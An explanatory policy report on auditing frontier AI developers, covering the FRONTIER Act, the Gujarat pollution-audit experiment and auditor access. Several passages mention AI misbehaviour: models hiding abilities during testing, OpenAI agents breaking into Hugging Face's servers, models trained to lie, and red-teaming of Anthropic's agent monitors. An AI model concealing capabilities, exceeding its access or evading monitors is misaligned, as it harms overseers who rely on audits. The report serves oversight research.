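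Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if training became much cheaper, a company could build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion and never need an auditor. The licensed assessments might also start late, or not at all if nobody qualifies, because they become compulsory a year after the government first licenses an auditor with room for a client.

In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking service, showed no action on the bill after the House referred it to two committees on the day of its introduction. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them would require outside audits of advanced AI developers, which fits the description of the FRONTIER Act. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on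 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### When an employee lies to the auditor

Suppose a licensed auditor asks an engineer whether a model ever tried to hide its abilities during testing. The engineer knows of three cases but says there were none. The auditor has met her and seen every document it requested, so the developer appears to have given the access the bill requires.

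The Attorney General could plausibly argue that a false answer denies the auditor information it reasonably needs, but a court might decide that a right of access only lets the auditor reach people and files. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, the FRONTIER Act does not expressly require answers to an auditor's questions, so even the duty to answer depends on how courts interpret "access".

The bill punishes false statements only if they are in the developer's own documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, a very large developer must send the government a *post-assessment report* that summarises the findings. A material misrepresentation or omission in it can bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The June draft had the same penalty for its post-audit report.

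If the auditor believed the engineer, it might report that the model had shown no sign of hiding its abilities, and the developer could then summarise this finding accurately. The government could argue that leaving out the three cases was a material omission, and this clause does not require it to prove intent. The developer could answer that it was obliged to summarise the auditor's findings and had done so.

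A developer also may not make knowingly false statements in the public report it issues with each new model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban could cover a lie told in an interview if the developer repeated it in the report, but neither clause would cover a lie told only in the interview.

General criminal law may fill part of the gap. Section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, with a usual maximum of five years in prison. The statement does not have to be made directly to an official. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled against a man who had lied on a security form he gave to his employer, a private defence contractor, which forwarded it to the Defense Department.

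The engineer's lie could reach the government in much the same way, because a licensed auditor sends its report directly to the Commerce Department. The lie's link to the government is weaker in the yearly audit, where the auditor reports to the developer and the developer passes on a copy. In both cases a prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer lied wilfully, whereas recklessness is enough for the British offence of misleading an auditor. Section 1001 would probably deter some deliberate liars, but it would do little to deter a manager who answers confidently without checking.

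A lie to an auditor may hurt the auditor more than the developer. The government must revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor verified turn out not to be acceptably safe. The July bill added an exception for an auditor that identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. An auditor that missed the failure because someone lied to it does not qualify. This gives auditors a strong reason to check what people tell them, but it is harsh, given that the bill sets no clear penalty for the person who lied.

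Congress could close most of the gap by adding one sentence that makes it an offence for a developer's officers, staff or contractors to knowingly or recklessly mislead an auditor on a material point, and makes the developer liable as well.

### Employees who tell the truth

The June draft would have barred employers from punishing people who reported a violation of federal AI law. An employee who won a case could get her job back, with double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights. But the draft protected people only if they reported to a regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, a supervisor, or someone else "working for the employer" with authority to investigate or stop misconduct.

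The list does not mention the auditor. A lawyer could argue that the auditor, being paid by the developer, works for it and has authority to investigate. That argument might persuade a judge, but accepting it would undermine the auditor's independence. The protection also applied only to information about a violation, or what the employee reasonably believed was one. An engineer who told the auditor about a worrying but lawful training method would have had no protection under this section.

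The FRONTIER Act leaves out the whole June section. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the government confidentially, and an employee could presumably do the same, but the bill does not stop her employer from dismissing her if the company finds out. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sharing information, so this omission is hard to justify in a bill that relies on access to staff. Restoring the June section and adding the auditor to its list would be enough to fix it.

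### What 30 days of refused access would cost

Both texts set a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation for refusing access, and count each day as a separate violation. A developer that kept its auditor out for 30 days could therefore owe up to $30 million:

30 days × $1 million a day = $30 million

A $30 million fine would be 6% of a year's revenue for a company just above the June draft's $500 million threshold. The daily maximum does not rise with revenue, so for a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same fine would be 0.15%. Refusing access for a whole year would cost that company at most $365 million, or about 1.8% of its revenue.

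Under the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, a $30 million fine would often be least burdensome for the companies with the most capable models. A very large developer has taken in more than $5 billion over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI, so the fine is at most 0.6% of that revenue and 0.3% of that spending. A large developer with barely $50 million in revenue over three years could lose 60% of it, though the fine would still be no more than 3% of its AI spending.

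The government could try to increase the total penalty by treating each refused interview or document as a separate violation. Ten refusals lasting 30 days each would then carry penalties of up to $300 million. The bill does not specify whether penalties add up this way.

A company might accept a fine of this size to keep a damaging test result secret until after an important launch. An injunction would be harder to ignore, but under the bill only the Attorney General or a participating state can ask for one. The auditor can only refer the refusal to the Attorney General and to states that have asked to receive referrals, and record the refusal in its report.

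### Licences and immunity for auditors

To get a licence, an auditor must show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and submit a plan that the government considers adequate. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. For the yearly audit, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Unlike the EU's rules for platform audits, the bill itself sets no waiting period for auditors that have sold the developer other services and no limit on how many years an auditor can serve the same client. Officials could add such rules for licensed auditors, because the bill lets them decide the details of the conflict-of-interest rules.

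Auditors may find it difficult to be both independent and expert. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects it to create a "free market of verifiers and auditors" that attracts former engineers from major AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry. Former engineers would know which questions to ask, but they may own shares in their old employer or have friends who still work there. The definition of independence could therefore determine whether the market has enough qualified people. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed auditors and threats to their independence.

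A licensed auditor would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the auditor's wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a careless auditor approved a model that then carried out a cyberattack causing $2 billion of damage, the victims could not recover anything from the auditor.

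Both texts take their definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers and distributors of emergency medical products. The June draft kept a reference to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the injured person. The July bill removed this wording, which is meant for products such as vaccines and doesn't make sense for an audit.

The case for immunity is that one catastrophe could bankrupt any audit firm. Without protection, the most capable firms might refuse the work or be unable to insure it. But immunity blocks a negligence claim against an auditor who never asked an obvious question, and the main remaining sanction would be loss of the auditor's licence. Auditors may not knowingly misrepresent anything material in their reports, but the clause that sets fines lists only developers.

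A cap on damages could have protected auditors from ruin without freeing them from almost all liability. Congress could also have limited the immunity to auditors that followed their own approved plan, so that an auditor that skipped a promised interview would lose its immunity.

### Who supervises the auditors

The June draft would have had a new Center for AI Standards and Innovation inside the Commerce Department license auditors. The centre's director could have sent assessments directly to the National Security Council, and the draft authorised $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from auditors and developers. But the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the director, who would have had no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The centre would also have had a duty to accelerate the adoption of AI, which the findings of the auditors it licensed might slow down.

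One confidentiality clause could have made the audits nearly useless to regulators. It prohibited federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's activity on the basis of information the company had given the centre about it. The sponsors probably did not intend this to block the use of audits, because other clauses required the centre to refer problems in audit reports for enforcement, but a developer's lawyers would have had a good argument that it did.

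The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives drops that clause and the centre. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors instead. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official too, and the bill provides no dedicated funding for supervising auditors. Its only fee would pay for a register of developers.

Unlike the June draft, the July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order can last up to 45 days. A final order can last up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

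With this power, an auditor's finding could reach someone who can switch off the system, as indirect public control requires. However, the Secretary does not have to act on an auditor's warning or explain ignoring it. An executive who defied an emergency order could go to prison for ten years, but the bill sets no specific penalty for one who prevented the order by deceiving the auditor.

### What the public would see

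Under the June draft, the public would have seen the developer's framework, its reports on new models and a periodic government summary of audit findings across the industry. The draft did not require anyone to publish individual audit reports, and it exempted those reports and their supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. The public would have learned what an auditor thought of a particular company only if someone chose to disclose it.

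The FRONTIER Act improves on this by requiring developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of every report. They may redact material such as trade secrets, security details and methods of preventing risk, but must describe and justify what they remove. For the licensed assessments, the Attorney General or a participating state can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad. METR had no such reviewer when Anthropic removed most of its strongest evidence from a report.

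The July bill still exempts the licensed assessments from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption does not mention the yearly audits, so someone could request the full version of an audit report if the government holds it, though the developer could rely on the general exemption for trade secrets. Congress would get copies of emergency orders but only the public audit reports.

State attorneys general can also opt in to receive reports and then sue a developer for penalties or an injunction. Most states elect their attorney general, so voters who want stricter enforcement could get it even if the federal government no longer pursued it. But a state cannot sue over a violation while a federal case about it is under way, and a federal case that begins later pauses the state's. The state can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal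 settlement might therefore stop every state from pursuing the violation.

### Objections and state laws

The June draft had supporters in both parties, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

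Safety advocates have good reason to object to at least one part of the texts, the rule that a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this rule, a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a considerable chance of killing many people. Much of the evidence about benefits would come from the developer, which has a strong incentive to be optimistic, and an auditor could rarely prove an optimistic forecast false.

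Developers can object that each auditor that sees unredacted files is another target for spies. The worry is reasonable, since attackers have already stolen a key from METR. To address it, the bill allows confidentiality agreements and, in yearly audits, inspection on the developer's premises, but it doesn't let the developer refuse the auditor altogether.

Workers would gain less from the July bill than from the June draft. Besides protecting whistleblowers, the draft contained proposals on layoff notices and research into how AI affects jobs. The sponsors left all of these out of the narrower bill.

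Developers would gain one set of federal rules in place of several state ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and explain how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's.

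The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The July bill covers fewer subjects, one of which is third-party auditing, but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. Developers and states would probably argue in court about whether the word "new" leaves existing state duties in force.

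This makes the gap in the federal duty to answer more serious, because federal law might prevent a state from penalising developers for misleading their auditors. The state could still use ordinary fraud law, since that does not target AI developers and the bill therefore does not block it. State protections for whistleblowers would probably also remain in force, since they are not on the list of blocked subjects.

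### The White House accord

The largest companies have meanwhile promised to hire auditors without waiting for Congress. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

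The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The FRONTIER Act could not produce an audit until much later, since its earliest deadline falls a year after the bill becomes law. But the December deadline is only for hiring. The audits themselves will take more time, and their value will depend on what the auditors' contracts let them ask and publish.

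Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That describes the enforcement fairly, because a company that turned its auditor away would be breaking a promise rather than a statute. If the company had advertised independent audits and then obstructed them, however, the FTC could bring a case like its first one against Facebook.

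The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House's record on openness is mixed. Earlier in September, a coalition had asked the president to publish another voluntary framework, which supports a 2 June executive order and covers government reviews of frontier AI systems. In its letter (ARI 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the process was confidential. If the auditors' reports under the accord also stay confidential, voters will not learn which companies answered badly, though officials may.

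## An experiment in Gujarat on who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, AI developers would choose and pay their own auditors, as large online platforms in the EU already do. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when someone other than the audited factory chooses and pays the pollution auditor. Auditors became much more truthful under the experiment's rules, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

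### How the usual system worked

Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly outside audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. A plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater. It sent its report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

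The written safeguards seemed strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and could close a plant that failed to submit one.

But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants in the experiment that stayed under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost an estimated 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

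### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old system.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit, from a central pool raised for the study. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually about ten days later, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

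In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers calculated an error for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the errors for water and air separately, then took the mean of the two averages. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

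### How often auditors gave false readings

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. These auditors had reported only 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

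| Late in the second year | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often audits showed a reading within the limit than repeat measurements did, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Audit readings for particles at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for particles at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

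The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but some auditors still gave false figures. The percentages in the table are shares of individual readings, and each plant had several, so they don't mean that 29% of plants were falsely passed. The old-system plants in this comparison were not a random sample, because the researchers gave priority to those whose auditors were working under both systems.

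That overlap let Duflo and colleagues compare the same firms' reports under the old and new rules. Firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when they worked under the new rules. This difference cannot be due to more honest firms taking the new jobs. Checking the firms' qualifications would not have solved the problem, because the regulator had certified all of them.

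### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed a report. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, reports a 28% reduction.

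A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. But they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, probably because they could expect severe penalties when auditors reported truthfully. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

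If an AI audit carries no penalty, changing who chooses and pays the auditors might therefore lead them to report more honestly without changing much else. If New York City assigned and paid the auditors of hiring software, applicants might get more accurate figures, but an employer could still keep using a tool with a poor impact ratio.

### Why one change might not be enough

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors are paid from a central pool but plants still choose them, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the fee is too low, even a randomly assigned auditor may skip the measurements. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can take a generous fee without doing more work, or accept a bribe.

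The accuracy bonus started a year after the other new rules, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the start of the year could have contributed.

The experiment does not prove that a central fund for AI auditors would work on its own. It also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people who repeat the measurements might start colluding with the auditors.

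Gujarat later adopted the main changes tested in the experiment. In 2012 the regulator's leadership approved random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, which took effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits whom, and plants pay the fixed fee. J-PAL describes this expansion but gives no results for it, so the evidence of success still comes from the original 473 plants.

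The national environmental audit rules that India's government issued in August 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar those with personal, financial or professional links to the project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique in Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

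### Which AI findings a second auditor can check

The repeat measurements worked because a chimney emits a definite quantity of particles, which a second technician can measure. A second auditor could check some findings about AI in the same way, by recalculating a hiring tool's impact ratios from the employer's records or running the same test on the same version of a model. A regulator could have someone repeat a random fifth of such calculations and tests, and could pay the original auditors according to their accuracy.

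But nobody can measure whether a developer's safety framework is good enough, or whether METR was right that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, so a second auditor can only offer another opinion. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with each other, they would do best to give the conventional answer, and one who noticed a danger the others had missed would lose the bonus. Paying for accuracy only on the measurable parts of an audit could lead auditors to neglect the rest.

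This method can only partly check answers from staff. A second interviewer could discover that the first had invented or distorted an engineer's answer, but the engineer could tell both of them the same lie. An honest auditor could also lose the accuracy bonus because of the operator's deception. Plants in Gujarat knew the audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on those days, which would make the auditor's truthful reading look too low compared with one taken unannounced. An AI developer could cause the same problem by giving its auditor a better-behaved version of a model.

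Random assignment and central payment could apply even to audits that depend on judgement, because neither requires the truth to be measurable. They would remove the auditor's main commercial reason to please the developer. Someone would still have to check that the auditor did the work, for example by reviewing its interview notes and the evidence for its conclusions.

### An audit oversight board

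*Outsider Oversight* cites the Gujarat experiment as strong evidence that companies should not choose or pay their own auditors. It also cites studies of vehicle inspections, which found that car owners favour lenient inspectors when they can choose. It recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them.

It also proposes an audit oversight board, within a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board would monitor auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. It could discipline auditors, require them to rotate between clients, and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, the paper's first author, had already proposed a board that would certify auditors, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). Regulators would arrange access to data for the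 certified auditors, including civil society groups that have no contract with the audited company.

The model for the board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed American companies. One study cited in *Outsider Oversight* found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, who typically audited foreign companies.

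This is good evidence for checking auditors' work, but listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. An AI board with only the same powers would provide something like Gujarat's repeat measurements, but not the random assignment or central payment of auditors. To come closer to what the researchers tested, the board would also need to assign auditors and collect the money to pay them.

*Outsider Oversight* prefers accreditation by a professional body to the government licences that the FRONTIER Act would require. It argues that licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service and that the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. The concern about supply is reasonable when auditors are scarce, but a professional body that depends on its members' fees may be reluctant to expel them.

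### When the auditor should be a public body

A government could also do the audits itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared audits in nine fields, including aviation, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They derived three steps for deciding who should audit advanced AI.

The first step is to judge how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are uncertain, the company's claims are expensive to verify, or the information is sensitive. The second step is to ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, and how many audits there will be. The third step is to choose the auditor based on those answers. Critical work goes to a public body or to auditors it appoints, while a large volume of routine work can go to private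 firms under public supervision.

In the United States, public officials are heavily involved in checking aircraft, where a mistake can kill many people. Private auditors overseen by public officials test radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous.

For AI, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take a direct part in tests for critical risks, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could examine a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States would need hundreds of public audit staff, and that American aviation has about 1,800. The AI estimate assumes the industry's 2024 size of $25 billion a year, so a larger industry would probably need more people.

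The comparison shows who audits what in each field but does not measure how well they do it. It rests on the assumption that an audit works better when the auditor suits the risks. A public auditor is free of the commercial pressure that distorted Gujarat's audits, but may still fail to ask the right question, as the Ombudsman did in the Robodebt inquiry.

### Expertise, cost and rotation

Random assignment could give a frontier developer an auditor who knows little about training AI models. METR caught Anthropic's mistaken answer about training because METR understood the subject. Drawing at random only from auditors qualified for the task would solve this, but there may be very few of them, whereas in Gujarat 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the first year. If only two organisations can examine a certain risk, a random draw changes little, and it may be better for a public body to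 appoint one openly or build its own team.

Cost is a weaker objection. The fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants usually paid, but auditors who were paid the usual price often didn't carry out the audit properly. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the changes cost $1,300 per plant in total and that the benefits of lower pollution were worth $7,300, but they warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions. AI audits will cost far more, and broad ones could be a burden for new companies. A levy that rises with revenue would put most of the cost on the largest developers. Stein and colleagues suggest a mix of industry fees and public money.

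A more serious drawback of frequent rotation is that each new auditor has to learn how the company works. *Outsider Oversight* notes that it could take significant time to understand the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform. But an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. The evidence for forced rotation in financial auditing is mixed. One study found few benefits from changing the partner in charge, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change, which suggests that the new partners noticed errors.

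Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. The EU lets an auditor audit the same platform for up to ten years, which is long enough to become too comfortable. A regulator could instead assign an AI auditor for three years and have its successor start in the third. The successor would learn the systems from the first auditor and could report any problem the first auditor had stopped noticing.

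## What keeps auditors from examining a deployed system

An auditor assigned and paid by a regulator has less reason to please the operator, but may still be unable to see how the system works. The operator may withhold access to protect its secrets, or change the system before the report is published. Uninvited auditors can also be sued.

### What each level of access reveals

An auditor with *black-box access* can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compared this with other kinds of access and noted that the voluntary outside audits of leading AI models known at the time had mostly been black-box.

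| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Faults that the auditor's own tests happen to trigger |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as how probable the model considered each word | Weaknesses that are hard to find from the outputs alone |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Rare failures, hidden abilities and some of their causes |
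| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the operator's own test results | Shortcuts in development and faults the operator already knew about |

Black-box tests can prove that a system has a fault but not that it has none, because nobody can try every possible input. They also don't show which part of the system produced a result. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and the auditor cannot tell what would happen if the filter failed. An operator that knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

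White-box access can provide stronger evidence than black-box access. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may flatter users by adapting to their politics. A black-box auditor could only collect conversations and look for flattery, while a white-box auditor could check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal. If the activity doesn't differ, the model is probably not tailoring its answers to their politics.

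An auditor with white-box access can also train the model further. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, but training on a small number of new examples can sometimes undo this. An audit of the public version alone could miss an ability that reappears when a customer or a thief trains the model further.

A right to ask questions mostly gives the auditor outside-the-box information. For example, if the operator explains who rated the model's answers during training, the auditor can look for biases those raters may have passed on to the model.

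While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Later experiments suggest that whether it holds depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

### When data can make up for missing access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from more access, data and computing power. They choose an audit task and a way to score an auditor's performance on it. They then train a small neural network, called a *probe*, to do the auditor's job with a fixed amount of each resource, repeat this for every combination of amounts, and record the best score.

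Each curve connects combinations of access, data and computing power that score equally well. If one curve connects full access and few queries with little access and many queries, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If extra access never improves the score, the auditor has little reason to press for it. In these experiments, "data" means the number of queries or sample conversations, and "computing power" means the size of the probe, so the results do not show what an auditor could do with more hardware in general.

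One experiment estimated a *fairness gap*, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. The researchers trained 1,650 simple models and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and seeing inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap depends on the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

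Another experiment simulated a dishonest operator. The auditor submitted one person's details, and the operator returned the model's answer for somebody else. A probe was used to detect these dishonest answers. Its score is the chance that it rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Full access to the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, raised the average score to about 0.69. Using more than about 100 queries per model added little.

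The researchers also tested whether a probe could detect lies by four large language models, using the same kind of score. The main test used answers from models instructed to deceive. With 3,000 sample conversations but no view of the layers, the probe scored 0.90. With 100 conversations and the layer closest to the output, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 conversations and that layer, it scored 0.98. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, so an operator could provide most of the benefit without revealing the whole model. Mistral was the only one of the four for which enough data could make up for the missing layers.

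The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More access or more data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned quirks of their training examples. A lie detector with an excellent test score may therefore fail to catch a new form of deception in an audit.

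These findings suggest that an auditor of hiring software in New York would gain more from complete applicant records than from the model's weights. An auditor who suspects the operator is swapping answers, however, needs to see inside the model. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. But two of their experiments used tiny models, and their curves show the best of 64 attempts, so lawmakers should not copy the exact numbers into a mandate for commercial systems.

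Auditors also need enough time and people. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers, three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices to examine seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the researchers had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and had so much material to analyze that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

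### Trade secrets and personal data

Operators have good reasons to limit access. A competitor that obtained a model's weights could use the model without paying to train it, and a criminal could remove its safeguards. An operator's records may also contain personal data about people who never agreed to an audit. Even black-box access carries some risk, because people have used it to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

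One remedy is a secure room on the operator's premises, where the auditor can examine sensitive material but not take it away. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

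In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The visit uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which showed that an outsider with close access could find faults the company had missed.

Such visits take time from both the auditor and the operator's staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard contracts and having a staff member coordinate each visit. Waiting periods could also discourage specialists from becoming auditors, though this effect is less visible.

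Supervising the auditor can also undermine the tests. Charnock and colleagues list supervision as a possible way to protect secrets, but *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends preventing the company from observing the tests, so that it cannot prepare its models to pass them. A reasonable compromise would let the company check what the auditor takes out of the room, but not see which tests the auditor runs.

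Remote access avoids some of these obstacles. An operator can let the auditor run programs on the model through a controlled connection without copying the weights. Or the auditor can write tests using a mock model and invented data, and the operator can run them on the real model and data. An auditor could study a benefits office's risk score this way without reading any claimant's file, but would have to trust the office to run the tests unaltered.

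Casper and colleagues warn that even with remote access, some internal measurements could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so they propose a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Another option is a *secure enclave*, hardware that isolates a calculation so that each side can keep its secrets from the other. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but as of January 2026 they had tested it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

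Operators can still use confidentiality as an excuse to withhold information. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer give evaluators whatever they request unless it tells them a specific reason for refusing. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions from a refusal without adequate justification. Secrecy would then count against an operator with something to hide, provided that someone independent can decide whether the justification was adequate.

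### When the system changes after the audit

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor would report on the largest AI developers at least every six months, but developers can release new models faster than that. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and reported on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that November. If one of the Act's audits had ended in August, the next would not have been due until February.

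More frequent reports alone would not solve this problem, since *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends a different schedule for each part of the operator's work.

| What changes | How the auditor keeps up |
|---|---|
| Management, safety culture and security practices | A thorough review once or twice a year |
| Training runs, new releases and serious incidents | A review after each important event |
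| Settings, the model's everyday behaviour and how people use it | Automatic monitoring that raises an alert |

Each audit report would state the conditions on which its conclusions depend, including the model version, the safety settings and how the operator makes the system available. If one of these changed materially, the conclusions would lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance until an auditor rechecked them. Certificates in information security and aviation already work similarly.

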